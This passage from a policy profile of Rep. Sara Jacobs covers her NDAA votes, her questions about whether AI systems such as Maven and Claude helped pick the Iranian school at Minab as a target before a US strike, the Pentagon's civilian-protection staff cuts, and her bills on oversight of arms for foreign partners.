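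Duffey replied that officials had consulted him beforehand and that he supported the decision. He said AI needs constant updates from its maker, which creates unusual vulnerabilities, so the Pentagon must be able to trust its suppliers. He added that other companies had since offered their services without Anthropic's limits. He did not say which narrower options the department had considered, but he promised to send more information.

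The law's wording supports Jacobs's argument. In a later Senate hearing, Mark Kelly quoted its definition of the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, according to the Office of Sen. Kelly. A supplier that openly asks for limits in a contract doesn't fit that description easily. Hegseth's notice to Congress cited senior personnel who said that restrictions on the use of Anthropic's products created national security risks, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

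The dispute also matters for section 1501 because AI companies know the most about how their models fail. A company that has seen the Pentagon blacklist a competitor over contract terms has a reason not to report its models' failures, and the program's protection for good-faith reports may not reassure it.

### Voting against her own provisions

Jacobs voted against the FY26 bill in committee in July 2025 because it did not limit President Trump's use of troops in domestic law enforcement. That December she voted against the final version, which the House passed 312 to 112 (Roll Call, *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA*, 2025). She objected to its cost of about $901 billion, to the military's strikes on boats and to the loss of the fertility coverage for military families that she had counted among her successes in July. In June 2026 she opposed the FY27 bill in committee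 because it totaled $1.15 trillion and did not limit Trump's use of the military at home and abroad.

She almost certainly opposed it again on the House floor in July. The Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* names the six Democrats who voted for the bill, and she is not among them. Another 205 Democrats voted against it.

A member's amendments stay in a bill even if she votes against it, so Jacobs can win a provision and still oppose the bill. Doing so carried no risk in December 2025, because the bill passed by 200 votes. The July 2026 bill passed by only four votes, and if two more members had switched sides, it would have failed, along with section 1501. She could argue that Congress passes an NDAA every year, so a defeat would probably have sent the leaders back to negotiate rather than ended the program. That assumption is reasonable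 in most years but was riskier in 2026, when the Senate's bill was also blocked.

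## What has she asked about AI targeting, civilian deaths and arms for foreign partners?

Jacobs has asked the Pentagon whether AI picked an Iranian girls' school as a target, and whether a person checked that choice before an American missile hit the building. As of late October 2026, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. She has also pressed the Pentagon to keep the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Her bills would tie American arms and training for foreign partners more closely to how their forces behave.

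### The school in Minab

At least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m. on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of young children. On March 11 the press learned that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed the finding to two US officials and noted that President Trump had tried to claim otherwise. The New York Times reported that outdated targeting data caused the strike.

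Jacobs wrote to Hegseth the next day, together with Jason Crow of Colorado and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. In all, 121 House Democrats signed the letter, including the senior Democrats on the Armed Services, Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees, but no Republicans did. The letter contains ten questions and set a deadline of March 20 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

In their third question, the members asked what role AI had, if any, in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations" during the campaign, and at what point humans reviewed its output. They also asked whether the military had used AI, including a program called the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy.

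The three roles raise different problems. An officer can check a proposed target against a recent photograph, but a legal determination, such as whether an attack is proportionate, is a judgment that a photograph can't confirm and that someone has to answer for.

The members did not allege that AI had chosen the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models, "data crunching programs" or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame.

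### What Maven does

Maven, made by Palantir, combines military data from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Users plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven is therefore the kind of decision-support system that section 1513 would cover.

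Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven during the campaign. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times described a narrower role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

A single team checking 1,000 suggestions in a day would have less than a minute and a half for each. The military has many teams, though, and haste on the day of the strike may not explain what happened at Minab. The missile hit the school on the first morning of a war that the administration had spent weeks planning, so the site was probably on a target list before the fighting began, and someone would have had time to check it again.

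The Pentagon has since relied more on Maven. In September 2026, its AI chief said the program had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

### An outdated file

Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers working from old information had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target unless they compared new images with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested such a review.

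Reports in the summer described earlier failures. Twenty-five senators summarized some of them in a July 13 letter to Hegseth (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

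Officials had another chance to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency," officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final call, but that is not an official finding.

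These accounts are compatible. If the database still listed a naval facility, Maven could have recommended the site while working as designed, and an officer could then have approved it. The fatal error would have been in the data they both used. Jacobs asked whether a human verified the target, but the answer could be yes even if that data was wrong. A better question would have been what the person checked the target against. The target check in H.R. 9729 comes closer to addressing this, but an officer might satisfy its wording by using the same outdated file.

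### The Pentagon's replies

Hegseth told *60 Minutes* in early March that "we're still investigating" and that American forces "never target civilians." When reporters asked whether AI had a role, his office referred them to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The command declined to comment because of the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

His assurance was about intent, but the law of war also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, which Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said the military "clearly did not do" in this case. She said the findings showed a violation of the law even if nobody had deliberately targeted a school full of children.

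The Pentagon responded to the letter by April 7. Jacobs, Crow and Ansari called the response "completely unacceptable" in the Office of Rep. Jason Crow's *Crow, Jacobs, Ansari Blast Unacceptable Response from DoD on Civilian Harm* (2026) and said Hegseth "refuses to answer questions from Congress." Their statement doesn't quote the response, so it is unclear what, if anything, the department told them about Maven.

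The full investigation also stalled. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had ordered it, and investigators reportedly submitted it in April. Senior Pentagon leaders were still reviewing it in July, according to the press reports the senators cited.

Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, an intelligence review that would help determine what had happened. Without that review, even a published report might not explain how an outdated record passed so many checks.

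The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame, though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. EconoTimes reported that the investigation was still unpublished on October 23. By then a UN mission had reported 157 deaths, fewer than the early count, and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Jacobs had asked in March whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a possible war crime.

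### The staff who protect civilians

Most of the March letter is about civilian harm and the staff who work to prevent it. The members called the civilian harm in Iran "alarming yet unsurprising" given the strain on the Pentagon's civilian-protection offices. They asked how many staff worked on civilian harm mitigation and response during the campaign, and whether the military had used "civilian environment teams," which study how civilians live in an area of operations. They also asked whether Iranians could report harm in Persian, Kurdish and other languages.

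They did not explain how AI made the effects of the staff cuts worse, but software can propose targets faster, which makes more work for the people who check what else is nearby. The Pentagon was losing those people as it adopted the software.

In 2022 the department adopted an action plan to protect civilians, and in 2023 it adopted a formal policy, Instruction 3000.17. Federal law requires it to follow a civilian-harm policy and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops guidance and training and collects lessons from past strikes.

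The Pentagon's inspector general reported on May 13, 2026, that much of this work had stopped. Jacobs, Crow and eight senators described the findings in a July 5 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026). The department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partially completed the other four, but the inspector general rated all 11 "at risk." Staff had left across the department, and the center lacked key employees and leaders. The Army had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm. The department no longer had all the people and capabilities it needed to comply fully with its own policy.

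Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that cutting the programs increased the risk to troops and missions. The cuts could also lead forces to misidentify targets, wasting munitions and lives. Cooper had said at his confirmation hearing that civilian harm "puts troops at risk."

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, cited a continuing review of the center instead of giving a plan to restore compliance. The department was checking that its policy and the center reflected "the current leadership's priorities and direction." By July the review was six months past the completion date Colby had estimated. Jacobs and the other signers asked when it would finish and how the department had used $11.6 million that Congress meant for civilian protection. They also asked whether Central Command, which had no policy of its own in February 2025, had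 one in place before the war.

The cuts cannot explain everything. According to the inspector general, hiring delays and a lack of guidance from senior leaders had already slowed the plan, and its steering committee had been inactive since December 2024, the month before Trump returned to office. The Minab record was also wrong for years while the department was expanding its protections. More staff might not have corrected the database, but because they were responsible for protecting civilians, they could have insisted on a new check when officials reportedly ignored warnings that the intelligence was old.

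### Her provisions in the defense bills

Jacobs's office says she secured two provisions during the House Armed Services Committee's work on the FY27 bill. One would require the Pentagon to give Congress its Minab investigation and publish an unclassified version. The other would require a report on how the commanders who run military operations are carrying out their civilian-harm duties, including what personnel they have for that work.

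The Minab provision would give Congress information it has failed to get by letter. But it concerns an investigation report that the military has already written, and Jacobs's office does not mention AI in its description of the provision. If the investigators wrote little about Maven, releasing their report would not answer the questions she asked in March. The Pentagon could also withhold details of its targeting software from the public version on the grounds that they are classified.

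Her FY26 request for a study of how AI could reduce civilian casualties shows that she also sees a protective use for it. In the Minab case, for example, software could have linked the analyst's 2019 note to the targeting database or flagged the new walls by comparing old and new satellite images, though someone would still have had to act on the result.

### Her questions at hearings

Jacobs has often pressed officials in person about the war as a whole. At a March 2026 hearing, she complained that the administration could not provide "any clarity" about the war, including its cost (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She told NBC News that Americans should "feel deeply ashamed" of the deaths at the school.

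At a budget hearing on April 29, she asked Hegseth whether Trump was fit to be commander in chief. Times of San Diego reported that she cited calls from worried military families and Trump's "unhinged" social media posts, and that Hegseth was visibly angry. The exchange drew attention to the president's judgment, but the letter's narrower questions about who checked the target would have been harder for Hegseth to dismiss as politics.

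Jacobs and Crow also demanded a Pentagon briefing on the Christmas Day airstrikes in Nigeria, according to a list of her statements kept by Capitol Releases.

### Arms and training for foreign partners

Jacobs supports military aid but wants more control over who gets it and what they do with it. In a Foreign Policy article, she argued that American counterterrorism in Africa often relies on forces that violate human rights, and that their abuses fuel the extremism those forces are supposed to fight.

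In March 2024, Jacobs and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland reintroduced the Upholding Human Rights Abroad Act to close gaps in the Leahy Law, which bars aid to foreign forces that have committed gross human rights violations. Because of those gaps, two special operations programs can provide up to $120 million a year in aid without human rights vetting, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs, Sen. Chris Van Hollen Reintroduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2024).

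In July 2025, Jacobs and three other Democrats introduced the Silver Shield bill to monitor how foreign partners use American weapons. Existing monitoring programs check whether a partner has passed the weapons to someone else, but not how the partner uses them. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Jacobs, Dean, Castro, Keating Introduce Bill* (2025), the bill would create a program to determine whether anyone had used American arms to commit serious violations of the law of war or human rights law. Such violations would also count as breaches of the agreements under which the partner received the arms.

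Her *Security Sector Governance Compacts Act* (2026), H.R. 9782, introduced in July 2026, relies more on rewards. It would require measuring how well partner countries govern their security forces. Partners that improved could receive more advanced training and equipment, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Overhaul U.S. Security Assistance* (2026). The incentive would work best on governments that specifically want American equipment, because others could avoid the conditions by buying from Russia or China.

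Her FY27 provisions would also keep the previous year's funding level for programs that help foreign defense institutions govern themselves and teach foreign militaries the law. In July 2025, she and Republican James Moylan of Guam introduced a bill to improve coordination between the State Department and the Pentagon, which share responsibility for security assistance.

Israel is the partner most closely tied to the Minab letter, since it began the war together with the United States. The last question in the letter was how the Pentagon was working with Israeli authorities to "harmonize civilian harm practices and policies." The question did not mention AI or suggest that Israel had a part in the school strike. In July 2026 Jacobs voted for an amendment to halt certain US funding to Israel. In *Rep. Sara Jacobs Statement on Massie Amendment* (2026), published by her office, she and 27 colleagues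 said they did not support giving Israel an additional $3.3 billion of taxpayers' money.

She argued in Newsweek in October 2026 that AI people trust would be America's advantage over China and would help ensure that systems around the world use American models. That argument is about winning customers and doesn't establish her views on exporting AI-enabled weapons, targeting software or chips. Silver Shield would apply to American defense equipment generally, so it would presumably cover an AI-guided drone. Targeting software would be harder to monitor. Investigators can often identify a bomb from its fragments, but they would need the partner's records to learn whether a program had suggested the target.
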